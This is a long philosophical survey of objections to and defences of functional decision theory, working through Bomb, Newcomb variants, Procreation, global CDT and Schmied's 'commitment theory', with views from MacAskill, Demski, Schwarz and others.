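Soares thinks she should reason this way even while holding the letter. He suggests she imagine that she doesn't yet know whether her world is contradictory. His slogan is that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". To find out what she would do, the predictor has to imagine her with a letter and a sound house, and her refusal makes that scenario contradictory.

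If Omega never made mistakes, this reply would be enough to deal with Bomb*. Nobody who takes Left on seeing a bomb would ever see one, so the story in which Fiona burns to death could not happen. But Omega does make mistakes, so the story is consistent. Soares allows for this when he says that a theory may make bad futures "very unlikely" instead of impossible. However, MacAskill asks what someone in Fiona's position should do, and a tiny probability shows only that hardly anybody is ever in that position, not that nobody is.

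In a footnote to the exchange, Ben Levinstein compares this sort of reasoning to backward induction, in which game theorists analyse a game starting from its final move. They may ask what a player would do at a point that rational players would never reach. The comparison shows that reasoning about situations that one's own way of choosing rules out is respectable, but it doesn't support taking Left. In backward induction, a player at such a point does whatever is best from there on, which in Bomb means paying the $100.

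*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* states the rejoinder most plainly. The agent knows that the bomb is in Left and that she gains nothing by taking Left, so it does not matter how rarely people end up in her position. Defenders of FDT had told the author that Left isn't chosen "for no benefit", because the agent is better off with an algorithm that outputs it. He answers that she is certain how the world is, so she knows that her act will bring no benefit.

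He adds a case in which everyone in the world has fallen into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates each sleeper and wakes only those he predicts will painfully cut off a leg thirty years later for no benefit. The predictor is right 99.9% of the time. By the policy calculation, an agent should cut off her leg if being awake is worth even slightly more to her than the leg. The author thinks this is crazy, because by then she has been awake for thirty years and nothing she does can make it more likely that she was woken.

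The sleeper's case is harder for FDT than Bomb in one respect, because it doesn't depend on an unlikely mistake. If she is the kind of person who would cut off her leg, the predictor almost certainly wakes her, and she then has to do it. But FDT's answer is easier to defend in another respect, because she has already received the benefit for which she gives up her leg. The case is Parfit's hitchhiker with a much greater sacrifice and no rescuer who benefits from it.

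### How the agent came to face the boxes

Abram Demski replied in the comments on MacAskill's critique that the description of Bomb leaves out part of the decision problem. He thinks anyone who states a problem should have in mind a definite way of putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's "construction". In his view, theorists should then judge an agent by how well she handles the construction, including the situations she avoids. Bomb's construction begins before the forecast, and MacAskill supplies its main probability by specifying how often the predictor is wrong.

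From that starting point, the odds are about a trillion trillion to one that an agent who would take Left does better than one who would take Right. Demski compares complaining about the unlucky exception to taking a bet at enormously favourable odds, losing, and then calling the bet irrational. A MIRI employee made the same point about people who board a plane that later crashes. We do not call them fools, because we judge their decision by what they knew when they made it.

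These comparisons assume that the agent made her decision before she saw the bomb. A gambler cannot withdraw his bet once the dice have landed, and a passenger cannot get off in mid-air, but the agent in Bomb can still take Right. She is more like a passenger at the gate who can see that the engine is on fire, and nobody would tell that passenger to board because planes are generally safe. To make the comparisons fit, Demski has to say that her decision is the output of her function, which the predictor had already used. But he and MacAskill disagree about whether she should decide that way.

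Demski's point is stronger as an account of what the two sides count as the same problem. Suppose MacAskill had left out the predictor and told the agent only that Left will kill her and Right costs $100. Carl and Eve would consider this the same choice as Bomb, but Fiona would consider it a completely different one and take Right.

He also notes that the argument for Left does not need unusual claims about mathematics. A game theorist could draw Bomb as a single-player tree of chance events and choices. The strategy with the highest expected value for the whole tree includes taking Left. Carl's choice follows from an extra requirement, subgame optimality, that each choice must also be best from its own point in the tree onwards.

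Schwarz rejects Demski's starting point. He would compare theories by how well they do in a wide range of decision problems, "no matter how these problems came about", though he admits he can't prove that his test is better. The agent's problem, by his test, starts with the bomb in front of her. Even the MIRI employee who compared Bomb to a plane crash conceded that moving from "only consider things downstream of you" to considering everything needs a justification, and that the case for it had not been as compelling as it should be.

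### Two principles that cannot both hold

In Bomb*, Guaranteed Payoffs requires the agent to take Right, because she can see both boxes and cleaning up glitter is better than burning to death. A second principle, that she should follow the policy with the highest expected value by her earlier probabilities, requires her to take Left, so no decision theory can satisfy both principles in this case. FDT gives up Guaranteed Payoffs without contradicting itself, because its rule yields one answer and the arithmetic supports that answer. MacAskill has shown that the theory has a consequence most people find appalling, which is a reason to reject it but not proof that it is incoherent.

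Defenders of FDT answer that Guaranteed Payoffs has unwelcome consequences too. It implies that the hitchhiker who has reached the city should refuse to pay the driver. The MIRI employee gave an example without a rescue or a threat, in which a reliable predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin. She wins $2 or loses $1. After the toss she can back out of paying, but the predictor pays her winnings only if he predicts that she would have paid had she lost. If he is always right, an agent who pays when she loses gains an average of 50 cents per bet, while one who backs out gains nothing. Yet once she has lost, she knows that paying will make her $1 poorer, so by Guaranteed Payoffs she should back out.

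These examples will not persuade Carl, who thinks paying is a mistake once the coin has landed. But they show that MacAskill is wrong to treat Guaranteed Payoffs as a neutral constraint, because it rules out FDT's answer in problems where many people find that answer attractive.

In *The Omnizoid-Heighn FDT Debate #1*, Heighn tries to keep Guaranteed Payoffs by arguing that the agent's decision happens twice, first in the predictor's head and then in her own, and that the principle should apply the first time. But at that time the predictor has not yet filled the boxes, so no one can see a bomb. The principle then concerns which policy to have, and no longer concerns an agent who knows what state the world is in.

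Demski would accept a version of Guaranteed Payoffs restricted to agents who were never uncertain about the outcome. That version doesn't apply to Bomb, because the predictor's error rate makes the outcome uncertain beforehand. MacAskill's version doesn't apply to the original Newcomb problem, because the agent cannot see into box B. So a person can consistently take only box B when it is opaque and refuse to burn to death in Bomb, as Eve does.

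## Whether agents who follow the theory do better

Defenders of functional decision theory (FDT) accept that Fiona will very rarely burn to death in Bomb, because people who choose as she does are better off on average. They defend the whole theory in the same way, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this the argument from utility. Fiona ends up with more than Carl in Newcomb's problem, more than Eve in the smoking lesion problem, and more than both in the desert with the driver. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that FDT is the better account of rational choice. They add that learning that a beloved daughter followed FDT would be great news, and that it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory from their children for the children to do well.

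One-boxers made this argument long before FDT existed, usually by asking "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" David Lewis answered for two-boxers in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). One-boxers see Newcomb's problem as a choice between a million and a thousand, but Lewis denied that anyone in it has that choice, since both options include whatever is in the opaque box.

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, develops this answer by distinguishing doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. One-boxers usually face a full box and two-boxers an empty one, so a difference in their winnings need not mean that one group chose better. Schwarz makes the point with an example in which a dinner host offers a five-star menu to guests who have endorsed causal decision theory (CDT), and rotten rat meat or stale bread to those who have endorsed evidential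 decision theory (EDT). The CDT guests eat better because they were offered better food, which is no evidence for CDT.

Wells also describes a problem in which, he argues, followers of EDT end up poorer than followers of CDT despite having the same opportunities. *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* replies that his example could describe any of four decision problems, and that followers of EDT do at least as well in all four. Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, offers another case in which followers of EDT predictably do worse. He thinks such cases prove little, however, because for almost any two theories, one can find problems that favour each.

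In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow (2021) has a one-boxer and a two-boxer, Carl, argue about which comparison of their winnings would be fair. Carl eventually decides that we should judge how rational an agent is by how much wealth she creates in the long run, not by how much she ends up with. He would presumably say that a one-boxer only collected the million that the predictor created.

None of this settles the matter for Fiona, because she and Carl disagree about what counts as an opportunity. Carl regards a full box as good luck that came before his choice, while Fiona thinks it depends on what her decision function yields and that she therefore deserves credit for it.

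### Four ways of keeping score

MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares keep changing what they mean by getting more utility. In some passages they discuss how well followers of FDT do in life, and in others how well those followers would do on average if they faced one problem repeatedly. This matters because different theories do best on different measures.

Suppose that 100 people like Fiona and 100 people like Carl face two transparent boxes, and that the predictor is right about 99 people in each group:

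| | People like Fiona | People like Carl |
|---|---|---|
| See a full box | 99 people get $1,000,000 each | 1 person gets $1,001,000 |
| See an empty box | 1 person gets $1,000 | 99 people get $1,000 each |
| Average | $990,010 | $11,000 |

Carl's group gets $1,000 more among people who see a full box, and the two groups do equally well among people who see an empty one. But Fiona's group has a much higher average overall, because many more of its members see a full box. This is an example of Simpson's paradox.

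The measures also give different results for the blackmailer who wrongly threatens 0.09% of the people who would refuse to pay. Fiona does $100 better than Carl on average if we count everyone the blackmailer considers as a target, but $999,000 worse if we count only cases where the letter has arrived.

Schwarz accepts that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, but he prefers to compare agents once they are in a given situation. Unlike the population average, his measure leaves out how an agent's way of choosing affects which situations she gets into. Carl and Fiona disagree about whether an agent should consider this effect when she chooses, so neither measure is neutral between them.

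A third measure is the total utility an agent gets over her life. Schwarz describes it as the test an engineer would use to choose which rule to build into an agent. MacAskill thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this measure most, and that it doesn't favour FDT in particular, because the best rule depends on what the world is like. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want his daughter to follow anything else. He also thinks the best rule for a human being would look nothing like the three theories, because nobody has time to work out the expected utility of every possible act. He follows rough habits of thought himself and is glad to do so.

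MacAskill also says that if his daughter might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope that she followed EDT. A reader objected that she either has the gene or lacks it, and adopting a theory later wouldn't change that. The reader is right about what a parent should teach her, but MacAskill is asking what a parent should hope to hear. Yudkowsky and Soares do the same when they write that it would be great news if she followed FDT. Eve evaluates things by how good the news would be, so this is an odd test for a theory that rejects her reasoning. A better test is which theory a parent should teach a child whom no predictor has examined yet. That test favors both one-boxing and smoking.

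The same distinction weakens an objection in *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, which claims that followers of EDT do best in the smoking lesion problem because fewer of them smoke and so they are healthier on average. This is true only if people without the lesion are more likely to follow EDT. If the lesion has no bearing on which theory people follow, EDT's followers get cancer as often as everybody else and also miss the pleasure of smoking.

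### Avocado and hummus

Demski applies a fourth measure to Bomb, which is expected utility calculated with the probabilities the agent held before she observed anything. He says updateless decision theory is optimal in a clear sense by this measure. He treats FDT as a looser umbrella term, and he mostly doesn't endorse the claim that FDT does better where its advice differs from updateless choice.

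MacAskill answers that the 2017 paper never mentions this standard, and that the standard leads to absurd advice. Suppose an agent at first thought she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. The standard favors avocado because that is the better choice by her earlier probabilities, but she should obviously have the hummus.

Demski replies that the standard applies to policies, and that the best policy is to choose whichever sandwich one turns out to prefer. Suppose the agent was at first 70% sure she preferred avocado, and that the sandwich she prefers is worth 1 and the other 0. Always choosing avocado is then worth 0.7, while tasting both and choosing the one she prefers is worth 1. She has tasted both and prefers hummus, so under this policy she chooses hummus. This reply fully answers the example. Nobody is predicting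 which sandwich she will choose, so in this case updateless choice and ordinary learning from evidence lead to the same decision.

The standard is precise, but it can't be independent evidence for the theory, because an updateless agent scores highest on this measure by using it to choose. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* points out that a follower of CDT can also claim to get the most utility causally, and a follower of EDT the most utility evidentially. Demski thinks the three claims are not equally good, because Carl and Eve would often choose FDT for later problems, while Fiona would keep her own theory. But causal decision theorists can accept that their theory doesn't recommend itself without adopting Fiona's measure.

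### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no decision theory does best in every problem, because somebody can always design a problem to reward a bad one. Their example is the rule of taking whichever option comes first in the alphabet. It usually does badly, but does very well if a predictor rewards people who follow it and punishes everyone else. Nobody would conclude from this that choosing alphabetically is rational. A causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem favours one-boxers in the same artificial way.

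Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor in Newcomb's problem doesn't care how people decide. If someone who follows the alphabetical rule has two options named "only box B" and "take both", he takes only box B, and the predictor, who foresaw this, has filled it for him just as she would for Fiona. But in the alphabet problem, Fiona would get nothing even if she chose the same option as him, because she would have chosen it for a different reason.

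They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in that problem. By this standard Newcomb's problem is fair and the alphabet problem is not. They say that FDT appears to do at least as well as its rivals in all fair problems, and that they have been unable to construct a seemingly fair problem in which it loses. But they have no formal definition of fairness, and one of their examples shows why it is hard to define. In this example, a game punishes anyone who does the same thing as a copy of Fiona, so Fiona always loses, while Carl may win. The game seems unfair to Fiona even though only the player's act matters. They suggest comparing her result with Carl's in a game that punishes doing the same thing as a copy of Carl, but they know of no general method for converting one game into the other.

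Schwarz asks what "depends" means in this definition. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do best, and Eve will consider that the right standard. If it means the kind of dependence that matters to Carl, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome depends partly on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent doesn't control. Schwarz concedes that there may be some reading on which followers of FDT do better over the long run in many fair problems, but he calls that reading "tailored to FDT". MacAskill adds that claiming success in an undefined class of problems is a weak argument.

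Demski thinks the paper could have avoided this complaint by using single-player game trees, like the one he suggests for Bomb. The payoffs in such a game depend only on chance and on what the player does, not on how she decides. Every problem in this class is therefore fair, and an updateless agent does best as judged by the probabilities at the start of the tree. This answers the charge of vagueness for simple cases, though Demski says it doesn't cover games with several players or agents who are uncertain about mathematics. It also doesn't answer Schwarz's objection, since Carl can still ask why he should evaluate a choice from the start of the tree.

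### Newcomb's Revenge

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz presents a case called Newcomb's Revenge, which he considers just as fair as the original. An agent again faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque one, but this time the predictor has worked out what the agent would do in the ordinary Newcomb problem. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the agent would take both boxes there, and left it empty if the agent would take only one. Everybody, including Fiona, takes both boxes in the new case. If the predictor is right, Carl gets $1,001,000 and Fiona gets $1,000.

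Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated a case like this. They grant that a problem can punish somebody for rational behaviour in a different problem, and they exclude such problems as unfair. Schwarz doesn't see why this case is more unfair than the original, in which the predictor favours people disposed to take one box. The cases differ because in the original the payoff depends on what the agent does in the problem she is facing. Carl will say this difference is irrelevant, since in both problems the box is full or empty before he chooses.

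Schwarz says nobody knows which of the two problems an agent is more likely to face. Let *q* be the probability that she will face the original and *r* the probability that she will face the Revenge, and let both predictors be 99% accurate. Being a one-boxer gains her $979,000 on average in the original and costs her $980,000 in the Revenge. One-boxing therefore pays if:

> *q* × $979,000 > *r* × $980,000

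So it pays if she is even slightly more likely to face the original. Fiona could presumably take this into account, because both predictors forecast the same output of her decision function. If she thought the Revenge was much more likely, she would take both boxes in the original too. FDT then wouldn't lose by Demski's measure, but its defenders couldn't say that it always recommends one-boxing.

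One reader argued that the original problem is far more common in ordinary life than the Revenge. People often judge somebody's character before deciding whether to trust her, and she does well if she is trustworthy. Hardly anybody rewards people for being the sort who would betray them. This argument seems right, and it is a better defence than calling the Revenge unfair, but it makes the case for FDT depend on facts about the world.

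### Procreation

In both Newcomb problems, the predictor examines the agent herself. Schwarz thinks FDT gives stranger advice when somebody else's choice depends on the same theory. In a case he calls Procreation, a man must decide whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT.

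Carl would have no children, because his choice can't affect whether he was born. Fiona, in the same position, reasons that if FDT recommended having no children, her father would probably have had none, and she might not exist. She therefore has children and is miserable, as her father was if he reasoned the same way.

Schwarz gives no figures, but the advice depends on them. Suppose a childless life is worth $1,000,000 to her, a miserable life with children $100,000, and never existing nothing. Let *p* be her probability that her father faced this choice and followed FDT, and suppose that otherwise he would have had her anyway. Then:

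> Have children: $100,000
>
> Have no children: (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000

She has children only if *p* is above 90%. If the life with children were worth $900,000, she would have them whenever *p* was above 10%, but she would also be giving up much less. The worse life with children would be, the surer she must be about her father before FDT recommends having them.

Several readers of Schwarz's post thought the case was contradictory. Fiona's reason for having children is that her father faced the same choice, so he needs the same reason, and so does his father. The first person in the line had no such reason and would have stayed childless, so nobody after him would exist. Schwarz answers that Fiona only needs reason to believe that her father faced the same choice. This avoids the contradiction, since an early ancestor might have been mistaken about his father. But Yudkowsky and Soares claim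 only that the theory succeeds when the agent's beliefs are accurate, so a line that started with a mistake is not a clear counterexample.

Another reader objected that the comparison gives Carl better options. Carl can choose between a good life and a bad one, while Fiona, if her father really did reason as she does, can choose only between a bad life and none. Carl does enjoy his childless life partly because his father had a child. In a family where everybody followed CDT, the first man would be happy and have no descendants. But if we average over the people who exist, followers of CDT do better. Fiona's family does better only if we also count people who were never born and score each of them zero, which is a peculiar way to measure how well a theory serves its followers.

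Schwarz's example also shows that FDT can differ from the rule an engineer would choose. Someone designing only the son would have him stay childless, because the design would not affect the father. Likewise, someone designing only one twin in the twin prisoner's dilemma would make that twin defect.

A reader suggested a less dramatic case, which Schwarz restated. Fred walks Alice's dog on Monday, and she pays him $20. On Friday she asks him to give back $9 and convinces him of the following story. Before paying him, she worked out whether, under FDT, Fred should return the money if she asked. She found that he should, and this amused her so much that she paid him $20 instead of the $10 she would otherwise have paid.

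If Fred follows FDT, he compares keeping $11 with keeping $10, so he returns the $9. If he follows CDT, he keeps all $20. Alice would have paid him $20 either way, because she looked at what FDT recommends and not at what Fred himself would do. The follower of CDT is therefore $9 better off, both in the situation itself and on average. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply, as they do to the game with Fiona's copy, that Carl would do worse in his version than Fiona does in hers, because if Alice had consulted CDT instead, she would have predicted a refusal and paid only $10. But this reply puts Fiona ahead only by comparing results from two different problems.

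### Changing what the agent cares about

Schwarz points out that changing an agent's preferences is another way to handle situations like blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma. So even if these situations are common, it doesn't follow that people need a new decision theory. If Schwarz wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build one that follows CDT and cares what happens to others.

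In his version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, each twin serves one year if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. Suppose each twin cares about the other's sentence as much as her own. If her twin stays silent, staying silent means two years between them and confessing means ten. If her twin confesses, the total is ten years either way. She can't do better than stay silent, so CDT gives her no reason to confess.

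Pride can likewise protect an agent from blackmail. An agent who would rather be ruined than give in will refuse to pay, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave her alone. When paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, she must hate giving in more than she would hate losing $999,000. She would then refuse even a blackmailer who threatens everybody regardless of how they will respond. Fiona would pay that blackmailer, because her refusal would not prevent the threat. Pride therefore leads an agent to refuse in some cases where FDT would have her pay, though evolution could have produced pride without anybody working out a theory.

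A reader objected that this approach confuses goals with strategies. He thinks of decision problems as tests that a programmer runs on code. The theory takes a problem and returns a strategy, which gets a score. If the programmer may change what the agent wants whenever the score is low, the tests no longer evaluate the theory. Schwarz replied that somebody still has to decide what counts as passing, and that in his view FDT fails all the tests in his post. He also thinks the case for FDT may depend on treating utility as money or years in prison, when real people care about integrity, reputation and punishing unfair offers.

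Changing people's preferences helps less when they already want the same thing. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ten people who can each pay $1,000 to vote and will each receive $1,000,000 if all ten do. They say that members of a group who know they all follow CDT will not vote unless they already expect one another to. That overstates the obstacle, because Carl will vote if he thinks there is more than a 0.1% chance that the other nine all will. If he cared about all ten equally, he would vote at anything above 0.01%. But if he is sure that somebody won't vote, his own vote is worthless however much he cares about the others. Members of a group like Fiona's vote because each expects the others to reach the same conclusion she does.

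A reader of Schwarz's post proposed an aircraft with three identical autopilots and a circuit that follows the majority. If two of them agree, the third has no effect on the flight. Its output matters only if the others have failed, and then the safest thing is to land at the nearest airport. An autopilot that considered only the effects of its own output would therefore choose to land, and so would the other two, even though nothing was wrong. Schwarz changed the autopilots to three human pilots who reason from the same data and vote on whether to continue. He thought that they should vote to continue, that EDT also recommends this, and that CDT seems to recommend diverting. He called this perplexing. He also said the problem looks relatively easy to set up, although he had earlier written that Newcomb's problem practically never arises in a world like ours. Making the pilots care more about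 one another would not help, because all three already want the flight to go well.

The reader expected FDT to do even worse and crash the plane. An autopilot that imagined a different output now might also have to imagine that all three autopilots had given different commands a moment earlier, contradicting its instrument readings. Schwarz found this worry reasonable but wanted a simple example to confirm it. If the autopilot imagines changing only its output for the present readings, its earlier commands stay the same and there is no contradiction. But its readings a moment ago were almost identical, so it is unclear whether the earlier outputs should change too, as with Fiona's weekly visits to the gym.

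## Evaluating acts, dispositions and advance commitments

Most comparisons between Fiona's winnings and Carl's show which kind of agent does better. Carl, who follows causal decision theory (CDT), can accept every figure and still deny that Fiona acted rationally when she left $1,000 in a transparent box. He would say that she had an enviable disposition that made her do something foolish. Whether he can separate these judgements depends on what a theory of rational choice is supposed to assess.

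Moral philosophers call the kind of thing a theory assesses the theory's evaluative focal point. Most theories assess acts, but a theory can also assess characters, motives, sets of rules or decision procedures. MacAskill uses the term in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* and adds that a theory can assess something directly or indirectly. Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism assesses sets of rules directly, by their consequences. It assesses acts indirectly, by whether they conform to the best set of rules, so on this view the right act need not have the best consequences.

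MacAskill also distinguishes a criterion of right choice from a procedure for choosing. Checkmate determines who wins a game of chess, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play worse than one who followed rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. Similarly, an act utilitarian thinks the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, but she may do more good by almost never lying and by being kind to her friends than by calculating. Learning that utilitarianism is true could even lead someone to do less good, if it made them seem like a person who uses others.

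### Global causal decision theory

MacAskill says that Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which procedure would give an agent the most utility over her life, and then call an act right because it conforms to that procedure. He understands CDT and evidential decision theory (EDT) as criteria that assess acts directly, so he says that functional decision theory (FDT) "is not playing the same game" and that comparing the three as rivals is odd.

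He prefers a global version of CDT, on which the right act, disposition or set of rules is whichever has the highest causal expected utility. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting may be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. That can happen if the agent will face the dilemma repeatedly, if people offer her chances to cooperate because she has cooperated before, or if they can tell what sort of person she is. MacAskill says much the same about blackmail and the hitchhiker. A parent could raise a child to pay the driver and still think, once the child was at the cash machine, that paying was irrational.

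People sometimes call such behaviour "rational irrationality". MacAskill thinks the term is inaccurate because it suggests that one thing is both rational and irrational, when in his view the disposition is rational and the act is not.

His charge works better against the argument from utility than against FDT itself. FDT's equation returns an act, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that an agent facing Newcomb's boxes should take only one. Carl thinks she should take both. They are rivals because they disagree about the same act on the same occasion, however they reached their answers. But facts about what agents earn bear most directly on procedures, and a defender of FDT has to explain why they also bear on acts.

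Demski replies that a theory can take "the output of the algorithm given these inputs" as its focal point. This is much narrower than a procedure for a whole life, so it avoids MacAskill's point that the best procedure for a human would be a messy collection of habits. Demski thinks the best procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should recommend the best acts. He calls this the "level-crossing argument" and says that distinguishing the levels carefully clarifies the argument but doesn't block it.

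He is right that a distinction does not refute the argument, but he still needs a reason to expect the levels to agree. One possible reason is that chess players need rules of thumb only because they cannot calculate far enough ahead, whereas Carl would lose the million even with unlimited calculation. However, the utilitarian who puts people off has a problem like Carl's, because others react to what she is like and calculating better would not help her.

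### From a good disposition to a rational act

Derek Parfit gave an example of rational irrationality in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). An armed robber threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly but thoroughly irrational. He tells the robber that he loves his children and asks him to kill them, and the robber sees that threats are useless. Parfit concluded that taking the drug was rational but that the man's acts under its influence were not. If an act were rational whenever it was rational to get into the state that produced it, asking the robber to kill the children would be rational.

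David Gauthier, whom Yudkowsky and Soares count among their forerunners, argued in the 1980s that an agent should choose among dispositions by their expected utility, and that acts expressing the best disposition are rational even when another act would yield more utility. People can often tell who would break an agreement whenever doing so benefited them, and they avoid making agreements with such a person. Someone disposed to keep agreements with others who share that disposition therefore gets opportunities that a cheat does not.

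Yudkowsky similarly suggests looking first at which agents leave with the most money, then using that to work out what is reasonable. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a post on Less Wrong, calls this the "Eliezer-Gauthier methodology" and objects that somebody can reward a disposition without making the resulting acts any more reasonable. In its version of Newcomb's problem, Rachel takes both boxes and Irene takes one. Rachel may wish she had Irene's disposition, but she does not envy Irene's choice.

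One reader replied that if Omega has read an agent's source code, the agent could take both boxes only by executing an instruction Omega had already seen, and concluded, "Hence only dispositions are of interest." This may be true if the program is deterministic and Omega reads it perfectly, but it sets aside the question of which act is rational.

Another comment on *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* helps Gauthier more. It is good to be disposed to ignore threats, but it is better to make an exception when the threat plainly comes from an accidental glitch in the other person's mind, because that would not encourage anyone to make threats. So in some cases where a good disposition seems to produce a bad act, the agent could have had a better disposition. This point does not help in Bomb*, Schmied's version of the bomb case, because Omega plants bombs for people who make an exception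 for visible ones.

In the 1990s Gauthier added the condition that an agent should carry out a plan only if she expects to do better by continuing than she would have done had she never adopted it. The hitchhiker should still pay, because without the plan she would have died in the desert. The agent who sees the bomb should take the other box, because without her plan she would only have had to clean up some glitter. Someone whose coin has landed tails should not pay the counterfactual mugger, because she would have been $1,000 richer had she never planned to. This therefore avoids FDT's most shocking advice, but a reliable predictor would not reward a person who followed the condition in the coin case.

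Fisher develops a revised form of Gauthier's theory in *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*. He concedes that intuitions about cases give no strong reason to prefer either this theory or CDT. He argues instead that his theory better serves the purposes for which people use the notion of rationality. This is a promising way to answer Parfit, because one odd-sounding verdict might matter less than how well a theory serves those purposes. But people use the word "rational" both when advising someone already facing the boxes and when deciding what habits to teach a child, and these purposes may favour different theories.

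In Fisher's theory, an agent acts on the disposition that was best at an earlier "critical point". In Newcomb's problem, Fisher puts this point before the agent visits the predictor. Readers have disagreed about whether the theory still recommends taking only one box if the predictor gathered her information before the agent was born, when the agent had no dispositions.

### Binding and resoluteness

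Carl can blame some of his losses on being unable to bind himself in advance. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended standard decision theory in this way in 2004, using a case called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them one by one to a woman in Eden, all within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she must leave Eden, and leaving is worth −10 to her. No single piece determines whether she takes finitely or infinitely many, so she accepts each one and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to take only the first hundred, she would get nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden.

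In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) derives a general principle from this defence. A counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. An agent can bind herself, in his sense, if she has an extra option that takes her directly to the outcome of any plan she might have followed. Willpower is not binding in this sense, and it would not help the woman in Eden, because a strong-willed follower of CDT who planned to act against the theory and succeeded would no longer be following it.

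The principle helps Eve, who follows EDT, more than it helps Carl. When the boxes are transparent, Eve misses the million only if she cannot bind herself beforehand to take only one box, so under the principle her loss doesn't count against EDT. Meacham then supposes that the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born. Carl can't affect that forecast, so he takes both boxes even if he is able to bind himself in any way he likes. Under the principle, his failure to get the million in this case still counts against CDT.

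Meacham rejects the principle, so both theories still have embarrassing results. He also shows that neither theory always recommends itself, even to an agent who expects to keep the same values, learn from evidence in the standard way and stick to the theory. A follower of CDT would expect to do better with another rule in Satan's Apple, and so would a follower of EDT in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, before she saw into them. Fiona needs no binding to get the million in either version of Newcomb's problem, so a defender of FDT could welcome Meacham's conclusion. But the defender would then also have to count Fiona's death in Bomb against FDT, instead of excusing it as bad luck.

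Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, discusses whether a rational agent needs to bind herself. Committing to an option can look pointless if she will prefer it anyway, and irrational if she will not. Andreou answers that some benefits are available only to people who restrain themselves. Someone may want a comfortable retirement but always prefer to leave the saving to her future selves. Each contribution makes hardly any difference on its own, so she never saves, although at every age she would prefer saving regularly to never saving.

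Such a person could use a precommitment device that makes it costly or impossible not to save. But suitable devices can be hard to find, and a procrastinator may put off setting one up. Andreou also considers resoluteness, the willingness to keep to a plan even when it conflicts with one's present preferences. If a rational agent can be resolute, paying for a device may be "a needlessly roundabout route" to what she could achieve by resolving to do it.

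Some philosophers defend resoluteness by evaluating ways of deliberating instead of single acts. They argue that it is rational to act on a beneficial way of deliberating. Andreou suspects that this contrast is too simple, because acting intentionally already involves accepting some constraints on one's deliberation. She suggests distinguishing between evaluating something as a whole and evaluating it through time. She thinks that as long as we evaluate acts and ways of deliberating in the same way, we will not get conflicting answers about which is best.

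The hitchhiker illustrates the suggestion. Her whole course of action, accepting a lift and paying $1,000 for it, is much better than dying. Once she is at the cash machine, handing over the money is a pure loss, and so is being the sort of person who hands it over. MacAskill gets different answers for the disposition and the act because he evaluates the disposition over a life and the act at a moment. Even if Andreou is right, resoluteness requires an earlier plan, and someone who first hears of Newcomb's problem after the predictor has examined her has no plan to keep to.

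### Commitment theory

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (July 2026), Schmied tries to reproduce FDT's advice without its claims about the past. Everyone agrees that if a person can bind herself beforehand to refuse a near-perfect predictor who demands $100, she should, because the predictor will then not threaten her. Because she cannot list every such situation in advance, Schmied proposes a single resolution, "the great commitment", to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have committed to.

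She doesn't need to know in advance what the resolution covers, because she can work it out when a case arises. Commitment theory is the study of what the resolution covers. Schmied distinguishes decision theory, which is about which choices are rational, from commitment theory, which is about how people should force their future selves to be irrational.

Schmied does not claim that the idea is new. He quotes Demski and Scott Garrabrant's 2019 description of updateless decision theory, on which the agent does "whatever your earlier self would have committed to do". Schmied's account differs in that his hitchhiker can pay the driver while believing that paying is irrational. She pays because she resolved to, much as someone gets up early because she told herself to the night before. In Bomb*, his agent weeps, reaches for the safe box and finds that she cannot betray her past self. He grants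 that nobody knows whether a real person could keep the resolution in such a case.

He thinks global CDT is less successful because it assesses many separate dispositions and may miss situations that the agent did not anticipate. His example is a counterfactual mugging that depends on a deterministic coin. Once the agent learns that the coin landed tails, she knows it could never have landed heads, so a disposition to pay no longer seems worth having.

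One reader pointed out that the great commitment has a similar limit. An agent who makes it for causal reasons will agree to set aside only what she learns afterwards. If she already knows how the coin landed, she has no reason to commit to paying. This seems right, so what the commitment covers depends on when she makes it.

Schmied calls the commitment tautologically good. Another reader replied that somebody could punish people for having made it, just as a predictor can punish any way of choosing. Others doubted that they could keep it. One was willing to give up a few hundred dollars to keep a past self's resolution, but said that in the bomb case "my past self is on his own".

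Schmied told someone who worried about locking in a bad commitment that if it turned out to require something crazy, a person could decide that she had never meant that. This makes the commitment safer but weaker, because if the agent can reinterpret it when it becomes burdensome, an accurate predictor will foresee that she will.

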